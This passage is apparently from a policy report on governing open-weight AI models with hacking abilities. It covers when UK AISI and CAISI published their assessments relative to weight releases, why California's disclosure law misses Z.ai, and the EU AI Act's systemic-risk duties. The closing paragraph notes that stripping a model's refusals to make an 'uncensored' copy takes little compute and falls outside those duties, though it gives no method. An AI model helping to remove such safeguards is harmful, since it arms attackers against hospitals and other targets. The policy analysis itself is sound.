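A government that learns of a dangerous ability before the weights are public can run its own tests, warn the organisations most likely to be attacked, ask the developer to delay the release or, if the law allows, block it. These options depend on enough time and access. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out, which left little time to respond. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, the weights had already been public for 22 days.

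Once the weights are public, a rating is mainly useful to defenders. A hospital can use it to decide how quickly to install updates, and a government can use it to decide where to send help. Authorities can also restrict which models public bodies use, or pressure companies that host the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law makes no exception for open-weight models, but it relies on disclosure and does not require state approval before a release. Z.ai, one of the most important developers of open models for hacking risk, is well below the revenue threshold. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and had doubled every year since 2022. Even if its revenue doubled again and California could enforce the law against a company in Beijing, Z.ai would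 not have to publish a framework.

The European Union's AI Act normally exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if the model has "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must then evaluate the model (including with adversarial testing), reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that make their models available in the EU.

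Computing power is easy to define but an imperfect guide to hacking ability. A rule based on total computing power could easily miss a jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which came entirely from later training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power only to decide which models to examine more closely, then testing what those models can do.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An order made before the weights are published could keep them private. A later order could stop the developer from offering the model in Europe, but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

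The Act also has limited reach over modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who publishes an "uncensored" copy usually has none of those duties.
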